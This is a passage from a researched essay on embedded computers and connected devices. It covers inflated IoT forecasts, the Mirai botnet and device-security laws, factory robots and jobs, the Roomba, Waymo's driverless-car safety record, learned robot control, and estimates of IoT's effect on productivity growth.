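IDC forecast far fewer devices than Ericsson, but it left out phones and computers. Both forecasts were well over twice the later count. Ericsson and Cisco, which had both forecast 50 billion, soon lowered their figures. Total Telecom's *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction* reports that Ericsson cut its forecast to 26 billion, and the lower Cisco forecast in the table comes from Cisco's *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My*.

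A broader definition would make some of the early forecasts nearly right. Adding the wired sensors that IoT Analytics leaves out, and about 10 billion phones and computers, to its 2023 total gives roughly 50 billion, only three years later than forecast. But according to Hunn's *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, Ericsson's forecast also included about 20 billion devices on mobile networks, not counting phones. IoT Analytics counted little more than two billion of these in 2021, a tenfold difference that no change of definition can explain.

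Later forecasters made the same mistake. In 2018 IoT Analytics expected 21.5 billion connected devices in 2025, which was almost exactly right, but in 2020 it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion. It now expects more than 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News, while Transforma Insights expects 48 billion.

Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013, told IEEE Spectrum that people were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions if they had a financial interest in them. Forecasters also had to guess what share of the devices sold would ever go online. One analyst put it at perhaps half for cars and accessories.

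The devices had practical problems too. A lamp that uses one radio standard, such as Zigbee, can't communicate directly with a switch that uses another, such as Z-Wave, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The owner may need an extra box to connect them, and a separate app for each brand. Large manufacturers did not release a common standard, Matter, until 2022. Software support can also end long before the hardware wears out. In 2016 Nest shut down the service behind Revolv, a $300 box for controlling a smart home, and the box stopped working. In October 2025 Google withdrew support for the first two generations of the Nest thermostat, which can still run the heating but can no longer be controlled from a phone.

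Smartphones also had incompatible systems and short software support, yet people bought billions of them. So the more important reason is probably that most connected devices do little for their owners. Someone still has to put the bread in a connected toaster. Transforma Insights estimates that the industry took in $368 billion in 2025 for hardware, connections and services, or about $17.50 for each device in use. IoT Analytics attributes its more recent forecast cuts to cautious business spending, a chip shortage and a weak Chinese economy, but by 2016 growth was already far too slow to meet the forecasts for 2020.

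### The same password on every camera

A connected device can be used to harm strangers even if it is of little use to its owner. In late 2016 a program called Mirai took control of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to attack websites and internet services. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai had infected 600,000 devices at its peak. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. If they all send data to the same target at once, they overload it and its ordinary users can't get through.

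Mirai's technique was simple. It searched the internet for devices at random and tried 64 well-known combinations of factory username and password, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Many owners had never changed theirs. When a manufacturer gives a million cameras the same password, a single correct guess works on every camera whose owner has not changed it.

The force of an attack also depends on the number of devices. A million devices each sending 30 megabits a second, which many home connections allow, together send 30 terabits a second. Some recent attacks were about that large, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets made up of more than three million hijacked devices.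 Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) finds that attackers still use Mirai's method, largely unchanged, on the same kinds of device.

The owner of a hijacked camera seldom notices because the camera keeps working, and the manufacturer has already been paid. Since neither has much reason to fix the problem, governments have begun to set rules. Since 29 April 2024, the UK has required each consumer device to have its own password or let the user choose one, as Simmons & Simmons' *New security requirements for connected products in the UK* explains. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for people who find security flaws and publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, though the law does not specify how long that period must be.

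The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, though most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that this duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, such as an old camera, but that manufacturers have to deal with flaws only during the support period.

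## Robots and driverless cars

A robot often has to work in places its designers never saw. Factory owners mostly avoid this problem by arranging the factory around the robot. Robot vacuum cleaners can work in unprepared rooms because their mistakes do little harm. A driverless car has neither advantage, and engineers needed decades of work and billions of dollars to get one onto public roads.

### Factories arranged around robots

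General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey in 1961, ten years before the first commercial microprocessor. It handled hot metal castings by repeating movements stored on a magnetic drum. Most robot arms still repeat a stored sequence, though with much better electronics. Feedback control holds each joint at its programmed angle, so the arm can return to the same point to within a fraction of a millimetre all day.

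A factory robot usually gets feedback on the angles of its joints but not on the position of the part it is working on. If a car door is two centimetres out of place, a robot without a camera will weld the wrong spot even though every joint is at its target angle. Factories therefore use clamps to hold each part in position, conveyors to deliver parts in a fixed order and fences to keep people out.

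*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) estimates that robot prices in six developed economies fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, and by four-fifths after adjusting for quality. But *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them, so most of the cost would remain even if the machines were free.

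Factories had five million robots in use at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 for 2029. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries installed 254,000 of China's 354,000 new robots, or 72%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These industries make large numbers of identical parts, which spreads the cost of arranging the factory over many products.

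Robots are rarer outside factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and nearly half of them moved goods, often in warehouses that the robots' owners also controlled.

### What factory robots did to productivity and jobs

Graetz and Michaels studied 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. The average number of robots rose from 0.58 to 1.48 per million hours of work (roughly what 600 full-time workers do in a year). They compared how quickly each industry added robots with how quickly its output per hour grew, allowing for differences between countries.

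Industries that were already doing well might simply have bought more robots. To deal with this, the researchers used data on American jobs in 1980, before robots were common, to calculate the share of each industry's hours spent on work that robots could later do, such as welding. That share predicted which industries would add robots, and robots could not have caused it. Some doubt remains, because industries with many such jobs may have had other reasons to become more productive, such as moving their simplest work abroad.

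Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which averaged 2% a year in the countries they studied. The version of their paper published in 2018 gives the same figure. Over 14 years, this adds up to about 5%. They quote an estimate that steam power added 0.35 points a year to British productivity growth over the 60 years from 1850 to 1910, which adds up to about 23%.

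It is doubtful that robots can keep up that pace. Graetz and Michaels found that each further increase in robots brought a smaller gain. In *Robots at work*, Almeida and Sequeira (2023) repeated the analysis with data from 25 countries up to 2017. They estimated that the effect of robots on productivity growth was between a half and three-quarters smaller in 2008–2017 than in 1997–2007, depending on the method. The financial crisis may explain part of the fall. Companies may also have already automated the work that suited robots best.

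Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how robots affected people who lived near them. They divided the United States into local labour markets (722, according to Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*) and estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if a tenth of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure from that industry would be two robots per thousand workers. To exclude purely American causes, they predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe.

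Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including jobs in shops and services that lost customers. Nationally, the same increase in robots lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The national effect was smaller because cheaper goods benefited people elsewhere. The national estimates rest on further assumptions about trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones. The most exposed areas had not been declining faster before 1990, and the result held when the car industry was excluded.

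Graetz and Michaels, by contrast, found no significant effect on total hours of work, though the share worked by low-skilled workers fell. Both results can be right, because a comparison of industries doesn't capture the jobs lost when a shop closes after layoffs at a nearby factory. Brown puts the American loss at about 400,000 jobs, which was serious for some towns but less than 0.3% of national employment.

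Industrial robots have had measurable effects on growth and jobs, which no one has shown for most household devices. They still fall short of the middle level of transformation, because the industries that used them made up just under a third of the economy in the countries Graetz and Michaels studied. Within those industries, people could do much of the same welding and painting by hand at a higher cost.

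### A vacuum cleaner without a map

In 2002 the American company iRobot launched the Roomba, a round robot vacuum cleaner, for $199. It showed that a robot could be useful in a home even though, as Moravec had objected, homes are not arranged for robots. Rodney Brooks had founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, and the Roomba drew on his earlier research.

Many early mobile robots worked in a slow cycle. The program built a model of the room from camera images, planned a route through the model and then moved. If someone pushed a chair into the way while the program was planning, the plan was useless. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks proposed doing without the central model. His subsumption architecture consists of simple behaviours in layers, and each layer connects sensors to motors:

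1. The lowest layer avoids collisions. It treats every nearby obstacle as a push in the opposite direction, adds up the pushes and moves the robot accordingly. With only this layer, the robot stays in an open space and retreats from anyone who approaches.
2. The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction, combines it with the pushes from the first layer, and sends the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command.
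3. The third layer explores. It looks for open space in the distance and replaces the random direction with one that leads there.

A higher layer "subsumes" a lower one by replacing its signals, but the lower layer keeps running. An engineer can get collision avoidance working before adding anything else, and if the exploring layer fails, the robot still wanders without hitting the furniture.

The first Roombas used a similar set of competing behaviours with cheaper sensors. A Roomba might begin by cleaning in a widening spiral. When its bumper touches a chair leg, an escape behaviour takes control of the wheels, backs the robot away and turns it. Another behaviour then makes it follow a wall for a while or drive straight across the room. The program has no representation of a chair or a staircase, but if a downward-facing sensor detects the drop at the top of a staircase, the robot stops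 and turns at once, whatever it was doing.

This works because vacuuming tolerates waste. If a robot cleans patches of floor at random, the share it misses is about

$$e^{-n}$$

where *n* is the total area it has swept divided by the area of the floor. After sweeping an area equal to the whole floor, it has missed 37%. After three times that area it has missed 5%. A person would be much quicker, but the owner can be out while the robot works, and a missed patch will probably be cleaned tomorrow. A lorry driver could not cover a city on the same principle.

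Owners soon found that a robot vacuum relying on simple behaviours could swallow a phone cable or spread a dog's mess across the carpet, because it could not recognise objects. iRobot added a camera and a map of the home in 2015, and in 2021 it introduced a model with learned image recognition to avoid cables and pet waste. By then Chinese competitors were selling machines with laser mapping, often for less. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024, when European regulators were likely to block it. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that made its robots.

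iRobot had sold more than 50 million robots by then, so its collapse is poor evidence against the product. The better criticism is that the Roomba never led to a robot that did other housework. Its simple behaviours suited a job that needs only a machine passing over the floor often enough, and picking up a sock is a different sort of problem.

### Turning left across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers can take over work that someone can write down as rules, but that people keep an advantage in work that depends on recognising patterns. They used driving as an example of what computers could not do. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to make sense of cars, signals, pedestrians and perhaps a police officer all at once. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replace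 the driver.

Part of turning across oncoming traffic is easy to write as a rule. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, it will arrive in four seconds, so a car that needs five seconds to turn has to wait. But a pedestrian on the far corner may step into the road and force the turning car to stop halfway, in front of the oncoming traffic. Whether she does depends on where she is looking, whether she is talking to a friend and whether the bus behind her is about to leave. An engineer can write a rule for each of these and still find cases the rules don't cover.

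Doubts that computers could drive cars looked sound in early 2004. That March, DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course with no ordinary traffic, and the best entrant covered 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Google began its own project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

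Levy and Murnane were largely right that nobody would find the rules. They did not foresee that programs would learn to recognise the patterns from examples, which made a complete set of written rules unnecessary.

### Why driver assistance did not become a driver

Carmakers spent the same years adding automatic braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. These functions did not add up to a driver, although that had seemed possible. One reason is that a system must be much more reliable to replace a driver than to assist one. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes it is meant for, which is an excellent result when a person is also watching the road. A car with no driver that stopped for only half of the obstacles ahead would soon crash.

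Assistance functions also leave the hardest decisions to the driver. Lane keeping holds the car in its lane and adaptive cruise control keeps it a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must still decide whether to cross the centre line to pass a parked lorry, or whether a police officer's wave overrides a red light. Engineers could add a function for each such situation, but there is no obvious end to them, and the functions would interfere with one another. Lane keeping, for example, would resist steering around the lorry.

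Tesla is the best case for the gradual route. It has sold driver assistance since 2014 and for years promised that software updates would make its cars driverless. In 2024 it made its largest change of method, replacing most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. When the company began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee still sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla built on cars that already had cameras and driver assistance, but it had to replace much of the software rather than add to it.

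### How a driverless car makes the turn

A Waymo car approaching a left turn has a detailed map of the junction, including its lanes, signals and stop lines. It works out its position to within centimetres by comparing the map with readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Learned models then use data from cameras, radar and lidar to identify cars, cyclists and pedestrians and estimate their speeds.

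Other learned models predict what each of them might do. The models might assign the pedestrian on the corner a high probability of waiting and a low but important probability of stepping out. The planning software considers many possible paths for the car, compares their risks and chooses one. The car repeats the whole process several times a second, so if the pedestrian leans forward, it can wait before committing to the turn.

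A driverless car needs far more computing than an ordinary control unit can supply. Waymo publishes few details of its computers, but the one Tesla began fitting in 2019 can perform 144 trillion simple operations a second. That is more than the 100 trillion instructions a second that Moravec thought would match the human brain, though each of his instructions did more work. All of that computing serves the single task of driving, whereas the chips in brakes and rice cookers are scattered across many tasks.

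Waymo's driverless cars still need some human help. When a car can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote worker, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path while the car continues to drive itself. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars made 161,824 such requests in California between July and September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles.

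A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars passed thousands of dead lights that day. But some cars first sent a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the remote team could not keep up. Cars stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers also find dead traffic lights difficult, but they do not depend on a shared remote team.

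### Waymo's size and safety record

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Bloomberg estimates, listed by city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), suggest a fleet of at least 3,600 cars. In California alone, Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

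Waymo still loses money. Its division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though both figures include other ventures. Driverless taxis save drivers' wages but still have to travel to their next customers. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

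The safety record is much stronger. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, including those that were not its cars' fault, with police records from the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash that injured someone | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
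|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Hitting a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes at junctions, the type that includes Levy and Murnane's left turn, had one of the largest reductions. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because many involve a person driving into the back of a Waymo, which the car's software can do little to prevent.

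Across all types, the reduction was 82% for crashes with any injury and 95% for those with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. The effect on deaths alone is even harder to judge, because the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles implies only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to show a clear difference.

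Waymo collected and analysed these figures itself, but other researchers can check them because it must report crashes to the US road safety regulator and it publishes the data it uses. In 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed version by Kusano and colleagues, led by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that this study found 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. These reductions are close to the later results, which cover almost five times the distance.

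In its comparison with human drivers, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

Where the cars drive matters more. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. The results therefore support a claim about city streets in mild climates but provide little evidence about mountain roads in winter.

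Human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many of them drive old cars. To account for the cars' age, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million driverless miles with insurance claims for recent models, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. In a 2022 simulation of fatal crashes, Waymo researchers found that a hypothetical driver who was always sober and attentive would have prevented 62.5% of them, compared with 75% for Waymo's software. Much of the software's advantage may come from never being distracted, which takes no unusual skill for a machine that can already drive.

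Driverless taxis have already made a large difference to people who can't drive. A blind adult in Phoenix can travel across the city alone in a car. But Americans drive about as many miles in 45 minutes as Waymo's safety data covers in total. Driverless taxis may yet change where people live and whether they own cars, as the car once did. As of 2026, they have reached too few people to count as transformative even in transport.

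### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers now use learned models to control robots that do many kinds of physical work. They usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people guiding robots through chores. The model takes images from the robot's cameras and an instruction from its owner, such as "put the plates in the sink", and produces the next second or so of arm movements. It then uses new images to repeat the process. This is in effect feedback control, with the learned model in place of an engineer's formula.

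Training on internet data helps robots handle unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its RT-2 model succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were not in its robot training data, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the same internet training.

Homes are a harder test because everything in them is unfamiliar to the robot. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five simple skills, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, and tested them in 25 places that were not in the training data. The robots succeeded on 74% of first attempts. Success rose to 90% when a general AI model checked the result from a camera image and had the robot retry after a failure.

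Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested its π0.5 model (2025) on longer chores, cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. The model had learned partly from mobile robots in about 100 other homes. Performance improved with the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100, the model did roughly as well as one that had also trained in the test home. This suggests that a robot does not have to train in each customer's house. The robots still made mistakes, such as failing with an unfamiliar drawer handle. A later version that also learned from its own practice folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

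Results were much worse when tasks had many steps. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household chores in a detailed simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for chores it only partly finished. Errors accumulate, so a robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35% of the time, unless it can notice a failure and recover.

These models have been improving fast, so scores from 2025 are better treated as a minimum than as a limit. They are still far from the road record of Waymo's cars, which were involved in one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. Manufacturers of household robots have also turned to remote workers. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, it offered to have an employee operate the robot, with the owner's permission, for chores it had not yet learned. The employee can see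 inside the home through the robot's cameras.

### One task in an open range of situations

Waymo's cars have a narrow capability by the definition used here, like a door lock or a fuel controller, because they do a single task that the company's engineers chose in advance. But that one task covers a wide range of situations. A lock only compares digits, while a car may encounter a mattress in the road, a funeral procession or a child in a costume.

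Waymo's cars can drive themselves but can't write a letter or load a dishwasher, so anyone who expects all difficult work in the physical world to require general intelligence has to explain their record. Decades of driver assistance did not reach the same point, which needs explaining if ordinary embedded computing can get there by adding functions. Waymo succeeded by learning from an enormous number of examples, with a large computer in each car and a great deal of engineering for one task.

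Driverless cars still rely on some general competence, however. Remote workers provide it when they answer a question every couple of hundred miles. Waymo has also begun to use a version of Gemini, Google's general AI model, trained further on driving, to help interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo had carried passengers without a driver for several years before it described this system, so it did not need a general AI model to start the service, though it may need one to reduce the number of questions.

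## The effect on economic growth

If embedded computers have transformed the economy, people should produce noticeably more per hour of work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers in general showed no such effect: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Embedded computers raise the same puzzle, known as the Solow paradox, and their effect is harder to measure because national statistics do not list them separately. Economists have mostly studied connected embedded computers, the Internet of Things, for which they can at least estimate spending.

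### Dividing growth among its causes

Growth accounting divides economic growth among the inputs that companies use, and assigns whatever is left over to total factor productivity:

$$y = v_L\,l + v_C\,k_C + v_N\,k_N + a$$

Here *y* is the growth rate of output, *l* that of labour, *k<sub>C</sub>* that of information and communications technology (ICT) capital (computers, software and communications equipment), and *k<sub>N</sub>* that of all other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. Each *v* is the share of national income that goes to the corresponding input, and *a* is the growth of total factor productivity.

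Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income, assuming that companies in a competitive market pay about as much for a machine as it adds to output. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that ICT capital earned 3.3% of income in American business between 1974 and 1990 and added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Dividing 0.41 by 0.033 implies that ICT capital per hour worked grew by about 12% a year.

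Total factor productivity includes the effects of new technology, better management and errors in the data. The cost of a tracking computer on a truck counts as capital. If the company then reorganises its deliveries and gains more than the computer cost, the extra gain appears in total factor productivity, where nothing identifies the computer as its source.

### A hundredth of a point a year

Espinoza, Kling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the impact of the Internet of Things on productivity in Europe*, applied this method to the early years of connected devices. American labour productivity grew by 0.77% a year from 2008 to 2014. ICT capital supplied 0.11 points of this, other capital 0.17, a more skilled workforce 0.15 and total factor productivity 0.34. To find the part due to the Internet of Things, they assumed that 30% of organisations had adopted it and that it took a third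 of the adopters' ICT spending:

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.11 \approx 0.01$$

For a worker who produces $100,000 of goods and services a year, a gain of 0.01% is $10. The estimate for ten European countries was lower, at 0.006 percentage points.

Espinoza and colleagues describe these figures as a likely upper bound, but their reasons suggest that the figures are too low. They note that early adopters tend to be large companies, which account for much more than 30% of investment. If those companies made 60% of the investment, the American estimate would double to 0.02.

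They also note that they used spending on equipment rather than the change in its stock, which excludes spending that replaces worn-out equipment. A new kind of equipment has few worn-out units to replace, so its share of spending can understate its share of the growth in the stock. Suppose companies spend $100 on ICT, and $80 of it replaces old equipment. If $10 of the $100 goes on connected devices and only $1 of that replaces old ones, connected devices receive 10% of the spending but provide 45% of the growth in the stock ($9 of $20). If connected devices accounted for 45% of ICT's contribution, the estimate would be 0.05.

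A better reason to think the estimate is too high is that it uses a spending share of one third from 2016, after the period ended. Espinoza and colleagues say the share was zero in 2008. If it rose steadily, it averaged about an eighth between 2008 and 2014, which would lower the estimate to 0.004. The paper also gives two values for ICT's contribution, 0.11 in the calculation and 0.4 in its review of earlier research. Using the larger value would raise the estimate to 0.04. With any of these corrections, the contribution is still about a twentieth of a point or less, though the method omits whatever connected devices added to total factor productivity.

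A survey of businesses supports an effect of this size. GSMA Intelligence's *The contribution of IoT to economic growth* uses cost savings reported by more than 2,000 respondents in 14 countries to estimate a productivity gain of up to 0.2% of GDP. This is the total gain, so if it took ten years to build up, it added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. GSMA Intelligence is part of the mobile operators' trade association, which has little reason to underestimate the gain.

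Espinoza and colleagues expect connected devices to contribute much more once adoption is complete. ICT capital added 0.6 points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, its fastest decade. If that boom were repeated and connected devices took 40% to 60% of ICT spending, they would contribute 0.24 to 0.36 points a year. The projection depends almost entirely on the boom recurring. If ICT capital contributed only 0.11 points a year, as in the paper's main calculation for 2008 to 2014, connected devices would contribute 0.04 to 0.07 points at the same shares of spending.

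### A projection of almost one point

*The Internet of Things and economic growth in a panel of countries* (Edquist, Goodridge and Haskel, 2021) reported far larger figures. When connections per inhabitant grew 10 percentage points faster, total factor productivity grew 0.23 points faster. The data covered 82 countries from 2010 to 2017 and counted devices on mobile networks, according to Ericsson's *Is there a link between IoT and productivity growth?*. Connections per inhabitant grew by about 30% a year in the sample, so if the devices caused the whole association, they added 0.69 points to annual productivity growth.

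There are good reasons to doubt that the connections caused the growth. A growing economy buys more trucks, electricity meters and factory machines, and many of the new ones come with a connection, so growth can also cause connections. China's connections grew by about 70% a year. If every 10 points of growth in connections added 0.23 points to productivity growth, China's would have risen by 1.6 points a year. But China was also building railways and moving millions of people from farms into better-paid work, which could also explain faster productivity growth.

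Another problem is that growth in connected devices is measured in percentages, so a rise from 10 to 13 devices per thousand people counts the same as a rise from 100 to 130. It is hard to see how three more devices per thousand people could raise the productivity of a whole economy by 0.69%. That gain would also be twice the growth in total factor productivity that Espinoza and colleagues report for the United States. Cross-country results of this kind have proved fragile before. *The effect of the Internet on economic growth* (Maurseth, 2018) used the same type of data to present counter-evidence to the claim that the internet had raised growth.

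Edquist works for Ericsson, which sells mobile network equipment and describes the research as a collaboration with Imperial College London. Ericsson benefits if governments and companies believe the result, though this does not make it wrong, and the article appeared in an academic journal. Ericsson also made the forecast of 50 billion devices by 2020.

Edquist and colleagues projected that the Internet of Things could add 0.99% a year to world growth between 2018 and 2030, assuming that investment followed the path of the earlier ICT boom. Ericsson says that spending on the devices accounts for only a small part of the gain, and that indirect effects on total factor productivity may be considerably larger. It also says that the result is "quite sensitive" to the assumed starting level of investment, for which no official data exist.

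The projection period is now more than half over. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2018, somewhat more slowly than in the preceding years. If the projection were right, connected devices would have accounted for about a third of that growth, and growth from all other sources would have had to slow sharply.

American data allow a closer check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put growth in output per hour at 2.0% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the 2.0% to 2.2%. This is a real improvement, but other research attributes much of it to software. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, found that software and software research supplied half of the 2% annual growth from 2017 to 2024, or one point. If the Internet of Things had supplied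 another 0.99, almost nothing would remain for better education, other machinery or any other improvement. Some software runs connected devices, so the two contributions overlap, but probably not by enough to rescue the projection. (Haskel is an author of both papers.)

Manufacturing data also count against the projection, because forecasters expected connected devices to create the most value in factories. American manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute. Connected sensors may have kept it from falling, but they did not make it grow quickly.

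### McKinsey's trillions

The best-known forecasts for the Internet of Things give its value in dollars instead of growth rates. In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey predicted that it would be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. The top of that range was about 11% of world GDP, according to *What is the Internet of Things worth?*, a World Economic Forum article by the economist Martin Baily and McKinsey's James Manyika.

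Six years later McKinsey lowered its forecast for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion. Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, attribute three-quarters of the cut in the upper figure to slower adoption. In factories, 70% of manufacturers had not got beyond trial projects. McKinsey had expected factories to gain between $350 billion and $1,075 billion in 2020, but later estimated the gain at between $140 billion and $360 billion. Homes did better than expected, partly because use of robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices in developed countries rose from 3% to 10%. The new forecast for 2030, between $5.5 trillion and $12.6 trillion, is similar to the old forecast for 2025.

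These forecasts come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on connected devices to the companies that might buy them. Its experts estimated how many users would adopt each application and how much each user would gain. The totals include consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, so not all of the estimated gains would appear in GDP. McKinsey also warns that some applications overlap and that it has not adjusted the estimates for risk.

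Chui and colleagues put the value captured in 2020 at $1.6 trillion, although their report also gives $1.3 trillion in one passage and a range of $0.74 trillion to $1.6 trillion in a table. The highest figure is about 1.9% of world GDP. If that value had built up over ten years and all of it had counted as output, it would have added roughly 0.19 percentage points a year to growth. To reach $6.3 trillion by 2025, the value would then have had to rise by more than 1% of world GDP a year.

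Baily and Manyika predicted in 2015 that connected devices would produce a second productivity paradox, with gains delayed because companies would need years to reorganise and devices from different makers could not yet work together. Because they expected a delay, their forecast is hard to refute with productivity data alone. The slow adoption in factories is more direct evidence that the forecast was too optimistic.

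### Steam and electricity were slow too

A technology that contributes little to growth at first may still become important later. Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam engines and railways added to British productivity growth, and compared the results with American estimates for ICT. Both sets of figures include investment in the equipment and the falling cost of supplying it.

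| Technology | Country and period | Contribution to labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| ICT | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| ICT | United States, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| ICT | United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

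James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did little to raise national productivity for the next 60 years. In its first four decades, it added 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the same as Espinoza and colleagues' estimate for the Internet of Things. Crafts concludes that computers raised productivity quickly by comparison, and that the real puzzle behind Solow's remark is why economists expected so much so soon.

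Electricity had its largest effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the Solow paradox. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised them around small motors. According to Buteau's summary of David's argument, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, factories could then be light single-storey buildings, because they no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright link this change to the surge in American productivity in the 1920s.

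This history supports the case for connected devices more than the case for embedded computers as a whole. Steam power spread slowly partly because it was expensive. Early engines burned so much coal that water wheels still supplied as much power as steam in Britain in 1830. One steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in 1830 and still cost £8 a year in 1870. Microcontrollers were already cheap enough for rice cookers in the 1980s, so high prices cannot explain a long delay in their effect on growth.

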